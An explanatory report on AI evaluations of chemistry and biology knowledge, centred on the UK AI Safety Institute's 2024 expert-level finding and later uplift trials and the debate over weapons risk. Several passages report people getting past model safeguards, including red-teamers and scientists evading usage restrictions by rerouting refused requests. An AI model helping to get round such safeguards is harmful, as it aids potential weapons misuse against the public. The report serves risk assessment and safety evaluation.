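# The UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 finding of expert-level chemistry and biology knowledge in AI models

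## What the institute tested in May 2024 and what it found

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI systems for capabilities that could endanger the public. The government launched it at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute published its first technical results on 20 May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul. Its chair presented them in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) as the first product of a year spent building the government's own ability to test AI.

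The institute tested large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which learn from very large bodies of text and write text in reply to a request. It tests them on chemistry and biology because knowledge that speeds up a medical researcher's work could also help someone make a weapon. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published that February, set the aim of finding out how far AI lowers the barriers for people who want to cause harm. The May results partly answered that question. Several models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training, and the safeguards meant to stop models from answering harmful requests were weak.

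### The questions, the experts and the grader

The institute ran the test in April 2024 on five models already in public use. It identified them only by colour (Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow), so readers cannot tell which company made which. Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model.

Experts wrote the questions, which fell into four areas, and the institute kept them private. An LLM may have been trained on a published question and its answer, and could then repeat the answer without working it out. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test or judging the quality of the questions.

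| Area | What a correct answer requires | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Basic biology | Material common in textbooks and widely available online | Two answered each question |
| Advanced biology | Knowledge from specific papers, or laboratory experience | Eleven, each answering a subset |
| Advanced chemistry | Knowledge from specific papers, or laboratory experience | Three answered each question |
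| Automating biology | A detailed understanding of laboratory robots, or of cloud laboratories that run experiments for remote customers | Three answered each question |

The question writers tried to imitate real requests. Some questions read like those of a novice with little or no laboratory training, and contain a misconception that the model must notice to answer well. Others read like those of a specialist who wants to work faster, with a niche topic and a good deal of jargon. The method follows GPQA, a public test of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search, but the institute asked for free-text answers instead of multiple choice. Later in 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explained in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that free text is closer to how people use a chatbot and stops a model from finding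 the right option by eliminating the wrong ones. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, but almost no free-text ones.

Scores like these mean little without an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same questions. The institute's experts had PhDs or relevant work experience in biology or chemistry. They knew the question format, could search the web and spent up to an hour on each question. These conditions were generous, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that experts with ample time and web access might represent the upper bound of human ability.

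Each model answered every question five times, and the institute averaged the results. With 600 questions and five models, this produced about 15,000 answers, too many for experts to mark by hand, so the institute used another LLM to grade each answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Staff tuned the grader to agree with human experts and then checked it on a separate set of answers. Of the answers that human graders had judged incorrect, it marked less than 1% as correct.

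It did worse with partial answers. AISI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the matches two graders would make by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.52 between the automated grader and the humans, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves. If chance alone would make two graders match on 40% of answers (an invented figure), a kappa of 0.52 would mean they matched on about 71% of answers, and 0.8 would mean 88%. The automated grader seldom gave full marks to a plainly wrong answer, but the distinction between full and partial answers was unclear. The figure of under 1% does not include partially correct answers that it marked as correct.

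### How the models did

All five models answered some questions correctly in every area, and basic biology was the easiest. Red, Purple and Blue performed close to the experts overall. Green was marginally weaker than the experts, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts and the other models, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in a thousand.

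Yellow's result should be read with some care because it depends on the partial grade, where the grader and the humans disagreed most. The probability given for the result accounts for chance in the scores but not for errors in grading. Still, grading errors alone could have produced the gap only if the grader had treated Yellow more harshly than the other four, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that the institute checks its graders for bias against particular models and against human answers.

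The finding that models came "close to the experts" also rests on a small human sample. In most areas, each question had two or three human answers, so a modest difference between a model and the experts could easily go undetected. The result supports "no clear gap", which is a weaker claim than "equal".

Performance varied considerably around the averages. On advanced biology questions that asked for ideas, Purple beat the expert baseline by combining very specific knowledge with some inventiveness about experimental approaches. On questions about writing code for laboratory robots, models sometimes made up the names of functions, the ready-made commands that code uses. Code that uses an invented function does not run, so a user would find the mistake quickly, unlike a confident error in scientific advice.

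### What "PhD-level" means here

"Expert-level" means that a model's written answers to a particular set of questions earned about the same marks as those written by people with doctorates or similar experience. The experts may not have been right most of the time, so the model may not have been either. The comparison also does not show that the model could do the work required for a PhD, which includes choosing a problem and keeping an experiment going for months when it does not work.

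The human baseline depends on who takes the test and how hard they try. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that when they paid people a base rate per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard. Many such answers would lower the baseline and make the models look better than they are. The institute tries to limit the problem by hiring people it has worked with for a long time and by asking colleagues how they would game a payment scheme.

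AISI said its chemistry and biology tests "were focused on knowledge retrieval", and it had yet to build tests of longer scientific planning and execution. It warned that people might use models in ways its tests had not anticipated, and wrote that its work gives no assurance that a model is "safe" or "unsafe". In February 2024, AISI had already described question sets as "broad but shallow tools" that show where to investigate further.

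### Scores since 2024

The models tested in May 2024 are long out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, the output of computational tools, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. AISI has not presented these as the questions it used in May 2024, and the number of questions and the categories differ, so the new scores are not a continuation of the old ones.

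On these sets, the experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The group included PhD holders and professionals the institute considers equivalent, such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, which makes the term "PhD-level" a little looser still.

The report puts the best models "up to 60%" above the expert baseline. This is a relative increase, not a gain in percentage points, because the report's chart sets the expert score at 1.0 and shows the best biology result at about 1.6. The experts scored 38% in biology, so the best model scored about 61% (38% × 1.6 = 60.8%). Models from 2022 scored about 0.6 on the same scale, or 23%. In three years, models went from well below the experts to well above them on the same set of biology questions, though the best still lost almost two-fifths of the marks.

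The lead was smaller in chemistry. Models passed the biology baseline in the first quarter of 2024 and the chemistry baseline only in the third. In the May 2024 test, however, most models already matched the experts in both subjects. Different questions and experts could easily explain the discrepancy.

The institute also tests troubleshooting, with written questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did so. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, or a little under 84%. A third kind of question adds photographs of problems a novice meets in the lab. Models overtook the experts on these in mid-2025. The expert baselines on the three tasks were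 42%, 48% and 64%.

Percentages above a baseline are easy to misread because the highest possible percentage depends on how hard the questions are. A model with a perfect score would be 163% above a baseline of 38% but only 56% above one of 64%. The score that counts as "expert level" also depends on the questions. On GPQA, OpenAI gives an expert baseline of 70%, far higher than on the institute's sets, and reports that its models improved from 39% with GPT-4 in 2023 to 92% with GPT-5.2 two years later. Scores rose in the institute's figures too, but outsiders can inspect the GPQA questions.

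AISI's list of posts, whose newest entries date from late October 2026, contains no second edition of the report and no new question-and-answer scores in chemistry or biology. The team has published on other tasks. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), for instance, concerns whether AI agents can re-create specialised biology software from limited public information. The December 2025 scores cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate how well current models would score.

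### From a correct answer to a weapon

None of these scores measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet and other public sources alone. An uplift study gives the same task to two groups, one that may use the model and an internet-only group that may search the web but not use an AI model. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

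The May 2024 test compared the performance of models working alone with that of specialists. It did not measure whether a non-specialist would get further with a model than with a search engine. A model could match the experts in basic biology and still add very little, because the answers are in textbooks and online. In February 2024, the institute had reported that web search and LLMs often gave users broadly the same information. It said that a model's coaching and troubleshooting might help more than search in some cases, but that its frequent errors might leave a novice worse off in others.

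The test result indicates a danger only if correct answers can lead to a sound plan, the plan can succeed in a laboratory, and that success can lead to a usable weapon. The dispute is over how much we can infer from the test result about the steps after correct answers.

Besides getting correct answers, someone making a plan has to know what to ask, choose between methods that each work in some circumstances, and put the steps in a coherent order. In *Long-Form Tasks*, the institute's account of how it tests planning, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue that short knowledge questions do not show whether a model can help a person. Experts write such questions to probe specific points, which a user may not need and which may not get them past a real obstacle. The institute's alternative is to ask a model for a complete set of instructions. In a harmless example about engineering a garden plant,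 human experts re-marked a small sample of the plans that an automated grader had passed as feasible, and lowered the marks of more than 70% of them. This shows that a plan can look complete when it is not, although part of the gap came from a strict marking rule about naming one component.

Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compare the problem to cooking: a good recipe book does not make anyone a Michelin-starred chef. Experiments also fail for reasons that the person at the bench has to find by trial and error, and Pencharz and colleagues concede that text-based tests leave this out. When the institute published its 2025 scores, it likewise wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge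 alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. Turning a successful experiment into a weapon raises separate problems of quantity, reliability and delivery, which the published descriptions of the question sets do not mention.

People can accept all of this and still disagree about the risk. In an example with invented numbers, a person has a 50% chance of arriving at a sound plan, then a 10% chance of making it work in the laboratory, then a 10% chance of turning the result into a weapon. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5%. If a model raises the first figure to 90% and changes nothing else, the total becomes 0.9%. One reader may focus on the risk remaining below 1%, and another on its having nearly doubled. If the model also helps with the laboratory work, the total rises much faster, but a knowledge test cannot establish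 whether it does.

Such a test can help rule out danger, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about a field is unlikely to guide anyone through difficult work in it. Even a clear failure is not conclusive, however. The model might do better with prompts or tools that the testers did not try, and the institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do.

A pass removes that reassurance without showing that the danger exists, because knowledge is necessary for the later stages but does not guarantee success in them. A pass also becomes less informative as more models achieve it. Once every leading model beats the experts, the result no longer helps identify which models would help a weapon-maker. Turner's 2026 review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is largely about the gap between what such evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk.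 The UK government's press release on the 2025 figures, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, likewise describes them as results of controlled tests and not as an assessment of the risks AI poses today.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen say that evidence is missing on whether instructions as good as an expert's help people perform better at a real task. In May 2024 AISI was already running randomised controlled trials to find out. These trials randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the model.

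## The case that expert-level answers are a warning

People who see the May 2024 scores as a warning point out that few people know enough to make a biological weapon, and that learning takes years. A model that answers like a specialist gives almost anyone an expert to ask. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) calls specialist expertise and tacit knowledge "one of the most important historical barriers" to biological weapons, and says that models may be lowering it. AISI concluded from its 2025 results that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding".

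*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. But the survey records only opinion, and its respondents worried more about pandemics than about chemical attacks.

The argument depends on what a model offers beyond textbooks and websites. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced model could be "a true assistant", able to pick out reliable information and explain know-how that is otherwise hard to find.

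Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues ran a classroom exercise in 2023 in which students questioned chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that within an hour the chatbots had identified candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to acquire them. The exercise did not show how much the students could have found without chatbots.

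The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to measuring what an assistant would need to know. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, helped to develop it. The questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and some include images. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. Chan and colleagues report that virologists answering questions in their own specialities got 22.1% right, while the best model at the time got 43.8%. Anthropic (2026) later reported 57.4% for its Claude Mythos Preview model.

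### Novices with and without a model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this knowledge reaches the people who use the models. They gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and compared those who could use several leading models with those who had only the internet. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each, with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

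With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The summary of the paper describes this as novices being 4.16 times "more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is a different quantity. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An accuracy of 5% gives odds of about 0.053 (0.05 / 0.95), and 17% gives about 0.205 (0.17 / 0.83). The second figure is about 3.9 times the first, which falls short of the odds ratio of 4.16 because the percentages are rounded. The share of correct answers was only 3.4 times as high (17 / 5). The two measures are fairly close because correct answers were rare in both groups. If the internet-only group had got half its answers right, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise from 50% to 81%, or 1.6 times as many correct answers.

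The researchers had expert scores for four of the task sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for the experts. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. These comparisons show that a person without training can produce specialist answers, but they depend mainly on the ten participants from outside science, and some participants in the study had tested language models before. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so more time might have narrowed the gap.

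Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who had a model's help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants were not using the models as well as they could have, and found that those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. If so, the benefit could grow as people learn to use models well, even if the models themselves do not improve. But deferring works on a test where the model is usually more accurate than the user, while in a long project a novice who accepts every answer also accepts the wrong ones.

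Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and suspect this removed much of the models' advantage. If they are right, models help novices partly by finding the right source, which is useful but less than an expert's judgement. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

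Safeguards did little to slow the participants down. Of those with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, though some may never have triggered a safeguard.

### Writing a workable protocol

Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, is harder than answering a question. AISI therefore asked non-experts to write one for a virology procedure. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using leading models as for those using only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

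The size of the benefit is less clear, because AISI did not publish the success rate of either group. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", which treats the odds ratio of 4.7 as a ratio of probabilities. The table shows what that odds ratio would mean for invented success rates in the internet-only group.

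| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | Times more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Each row would be worrying for a different reason. In the first row, four out of five novices still fail with the model's help, while in the last, half would have succeeded without it.

For the long-form tasks it sets the models themselves, AISI calls a protocol "feasible" if it scores at least 5 out of 10 against a list of requirements written by specialists. Each score requires everything that the lower scores do, plus something more. An automated grader works up the list and stops at the first requirement that the protocol fails to meet. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would not work as written. From 5 upwards, a higher score means a better chance of success.

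This method prevents a long, knowledgeable answer from earning a high mark when one essential part is missing. A separate partial-credit score records how much else the answer got right. Pencharz and colleagues run the grader ten times on each answer and take the median, then ask two experts to check five of the answers it passed on each task. These checks are necessary because experts often marked down the plans for the garden plant. AISI has also tried some model-written protocols in a wet lab, which is stronger evidence than any grader's score. It reports that models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024, and that they do in seconds what takes an expert several hours.

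### How much laboratory skill does someone need?

A person with a good protocol still has to carry it out. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argued on behalf of SecureBio that people make this obstacle look larger than it is by treating very different skills as one. They arrange the skills by how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
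|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. They warn that biosecurity professionals "risk overrelying on lab inexperience as a security strategy".

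The evidence that many people can learn basic techniques is better than the evidence that those techniques are enough to make a weapon. Many students have learned them, although most had teachers, equipment and classmates. Whether the techniques are enough depends on how often a project would run into a problem that no document explains, and the number of graduates doesn't measure that.

The argument is harder to dismiss, however, when combined with the test scores. If a project needs little expert judgement, a patient novice could learn the rest. If it needs a lot, a model might supply some of it, since models now beat specialists on written troubleshooting questions. One can be reassured only by believing that the project needs expert judgement that a model cannot put into words.

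### Why trained people may gain the most

Some people already have the laboratory skills. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts could use a model to work in a neighbouring field, while experts in the field itself would mostly gain speed and breadth. The warning is then about trained people, who are far fewer than novices but may each need much less help.

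OpenAI compared 50 biologists with 50 students in a 2024 trial. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy at planning tasks rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence that experts benefit more.

Anthropic found a clearer effect in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The company asked biologists with PhDs, none of them weapons specialists, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure in 16 hours. Twelve used a version of the model without its safeguards, and six had only the internet. Graders marked the protocols out of 96 points and looked for 18 critical failures, each enough to make the procedure fail.

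Anthropic reports that the group with the model wrote significantly better protocols. In published accounts, that group averaged 0.64 of the available points, while biologists with only the internet averaged 0.37. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives the control average as 0.27. The figures may differ because the results also include a control group from an earlier trial. The gap is large with either figure, but the comparison group had only six people.

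Yet nobody wrote a complete protocol. The biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and even the best protocol had two. Their protocols, which scored 0.64 on average, therefore typically contained much correct material but also several faults that would each ruin the work. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

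Those who see a warning can reply that the faults are becoming fewer. Biologists using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 critical failures. But the trend is not steady. Users of the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, although they had an extra day to fit in their 16 hours.

Anthropic's later system cards, the documents it publishes on each model's abilities and risks, contain stronger evidence that a model can substitute for specialist knowledge. To test Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs the defensive task of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist scored higher than every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work, done in 16 hours, would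 have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

Every team had the model, so the exercise could not show how much the two kinds of biologist would have differed without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better because they noticed technical problems that the model had not mentioned, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the others'.

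The results for attack planning remained weaker. Five teams using Mythos 5 reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but graders found critical gaps in every plan. Seven chemists with the model did better than three with only the internet. Their plans looked plausible on paper but ran into problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urged Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments. Both requests seem reasonable given how small the groups were.

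### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions without proof that their models were dangerous. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days, some with only basic internet resources and some who could also use Claude without its safeguards. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, so it released the model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology even though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

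These decisions reversed the burden of proof. Once models no longer failed the tests, the companies acted as if the danger might be real.

The safeguards have made misuse harder but have not prevented it. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, by trying to get them to answer requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. AISI has still found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

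### Five cases from real use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added evidence of what some scientists had been doing with models on their own, outside trials. It describes five cases in which working scientists did research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The scientists or their intermediaries had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where customers can use Claude.

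In the first case, Anthropic's automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers, whose developers later arranged for other companies' models to handle requests that Claude refused. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters had confined this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help limited and mainly clerical. In the third, a user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on viruses in about an hour.

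The other two cases involved the computer-aided design of toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The filters mostly let this work through, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons. Experts whose new research has both medical and harmful uses pose a different problem, because their requests can look the same whatever they intend.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and says the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats". Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, goes further. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he calls them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. But Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that one cannot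 tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Scientists may hide their location because their work is secret, or because they want the same tools as their colleagues abroad.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better, since Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries that an outsider would need to judge intent. The cases show that trained scientists doing potentially dangerous research want these models enough to evade restrictions, but not how much further the scientists got than they would have without Claude. The public also cannot tell how common such use is, because it knows only what a company chooses to disclose. In a comment that Gounder reproduces, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, noted that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary and that no US government policy requires developers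 to assess their models for such risks.

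## The case that expert-level answers show little about weapons

Sceptics object that neither Anthropic's five cases nor the May 2024 test shows how much further people get with a model than with a search engine. They also doubt that a lack of information stops most would-be attackers. Since July 2026 they have been able to cite a large trial in which novices with a model often wrote expert-quality plans, but clearly outdid novices without one in only one of four fields.

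### What people could already find

A model that answers a dangerous question adds little risk if a web search would have answered it too. Two studies published in January 2024 made this comparison, and neither found a statistically significant gain from using a model over using the internet alone.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, a US research organisation, asked teams of three to play attackers planning a biological attack. They wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two each had a chatbot as well. RAND did not name the two chatbots, which dated from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

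Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores into one measure of viability:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

Multiplying the scores penalises a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other. Scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

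The study's main comparison used 12 teams, or 36 people, although summaries often cite the full 15 teams or 45 participants. The four teams with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and the eight with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. No team's plan reached the scale's satisfactory range.

The study had so few teams that it could have missed a useful gain. Dividing the gap by its published t-value (0.22 / 0.49) gives a standard error of about 0.45, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Mouton and colleagues say they would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect a difference of 0.22. Walsh (2024) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND may have overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the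 risk of an attack, when it had studied only the writing of plans.

The chatbots' safeguards also affected the result. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but some of its users lost time checking its answers. The study therefore shows what two chatbots with safeguards offered in 2023, which may understate the underlying models' knowledge.

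RAND ran three extra teams, all with a chatbot. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and earned the highest score of all, 5.24. But Mouton and colleagues found that it succeeded mainly by reading published research carefully. Its first place is also doubtful. The runner-up was only slightly behind at 5.11, and the winning plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

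OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the GPT-4 trial of 50 biologists and 50 students. OpenAI split each group at random and compared the 25 people who had the model with the 25 who did not. Participants worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and typically finished in about three hours. Graders did not know who had used the model.

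The biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. This could partly explain why the biologists gained more.

OpenAI's finding of no significant gain also depends on how it corrected for testing many outcomes. Testing more outcomes raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, each result would have to meet a threshold of 0.5%. This makes false alarms less likely but also makes real effects easier to miss. In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also warns that in this field a missed danger may be far worse than a false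 alarm.

The 2024 studies were weak evidence of safety even for the models they tested, and those models are now old. Zhang and colleagues and AISI have found clear gains over using the internet alone, so sceptics can no longer say that models add nothing to a web search on written tasks. But they are still right to insist on comparing models with internet access alone.

### Information is one link in the chain

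Someone with good information still needs materials, equipment and skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the research and describes biological risk as a chain from harmful intention, through design and laboratory work, to release. A language model mainly helps near the start. The reviewers knew of no study that had measured how help with information affects the later stages, and they concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

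Peppin and colleagues were nearly as critical of the evidence for safety. They compared four early studies of language models. Three involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and Anthropic's left out its sample size and much of its method. They also found that researchers still had trouble applying the predictions of specialised AI tools for biology, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, outside simulations. They wanted future work to cover the whole chain and to concentrate on models built for biology. Some of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which sell language models, though most came from universities and research institutes.

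In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even well-funded state programmes fell short because they lacked tacit knowledge and the organisation to build it up and pass it on. If she is right, much of what a weapons programme needs is in the habits of people who have worked together for years, and a newcomer cannot get it from a document or a chatbot.

The record of terrorism also seems to support the sceptics. Mouton and colleagues count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or fewer than two in 10,000, and the median number of deaths was zero. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting tips were already "just a quick internet search away". Because bioterrorism is still rare, it reasoned that the bottleneck is more likely to be access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as virology.

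The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina made a moderate version of the case in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (September 2026). She accepts that AI speeds up work that used to take years of training, including reviewing research and designing experiments. But people would still have to grow, modify and handle dangerous pathogens in a laboratory, and she expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future. She thinks the scientists in Anthropic's cases only obtained knowledge faster. She leaves open how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

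The chain argument is sound within its limits, but history is a poor guide to how much a new tool changes. Attacks may be rare because few people want to carry them out, and the programmes that failed had no AI assistant to consult. Some of them seem to have failed because they lacked knowledge. According to Mouton and colleagues, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with a biological weapon because it did not understand the bacterium it was using. OpenAI's list of likely bottlenecks also includes expertise, and newer models outscore specialists on written questions that require it.

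Others dispute the weight sceptics put on tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments based on it may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can master difficult chemistry, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus. SecureBio argues that the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills. That argument is more relevant to Ouagrham-Gormley's history, because a state that wants a dependable arsenal has to meet a higher standard than a small group that wants to hurt people once.

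Peppin and colleagues mention estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. That may reassure sceptics, but the estimates date from 2022 and 2024, and the dispute is about whether better models will increase the number.

### Expert-level plans without uplift

Amazon tested more directly whether expert-level output comes with uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 one-person "red teams" that planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The chemical, biological and radiological planners had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had not completed a degree in it. The nuclear planners needed no background, and they had to plan how to obtain and smuggle material, not how to build a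 weapon.

Amazon divided the participants into three groups:

- The control group planned for one day with only the internet.
- The treatment group planned for one day with an unreleased model.
- The crossover group planned with only the internet on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second.

This let Amazon measure two kinds of help. To see whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch, Amazon compared the treatment group's plans with all the plans written on the first day without the model. To see whether it helped people improve a plan, Amazon compared the crossover group's revised plans with that group's original ones. Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model, and each plan received four to six assessments.

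A gain counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Separately, specialists judged whether the plans written with the model contained instruction as good as an experienced teacher with a PhD would give.

| Field | Plans written with the model | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
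|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

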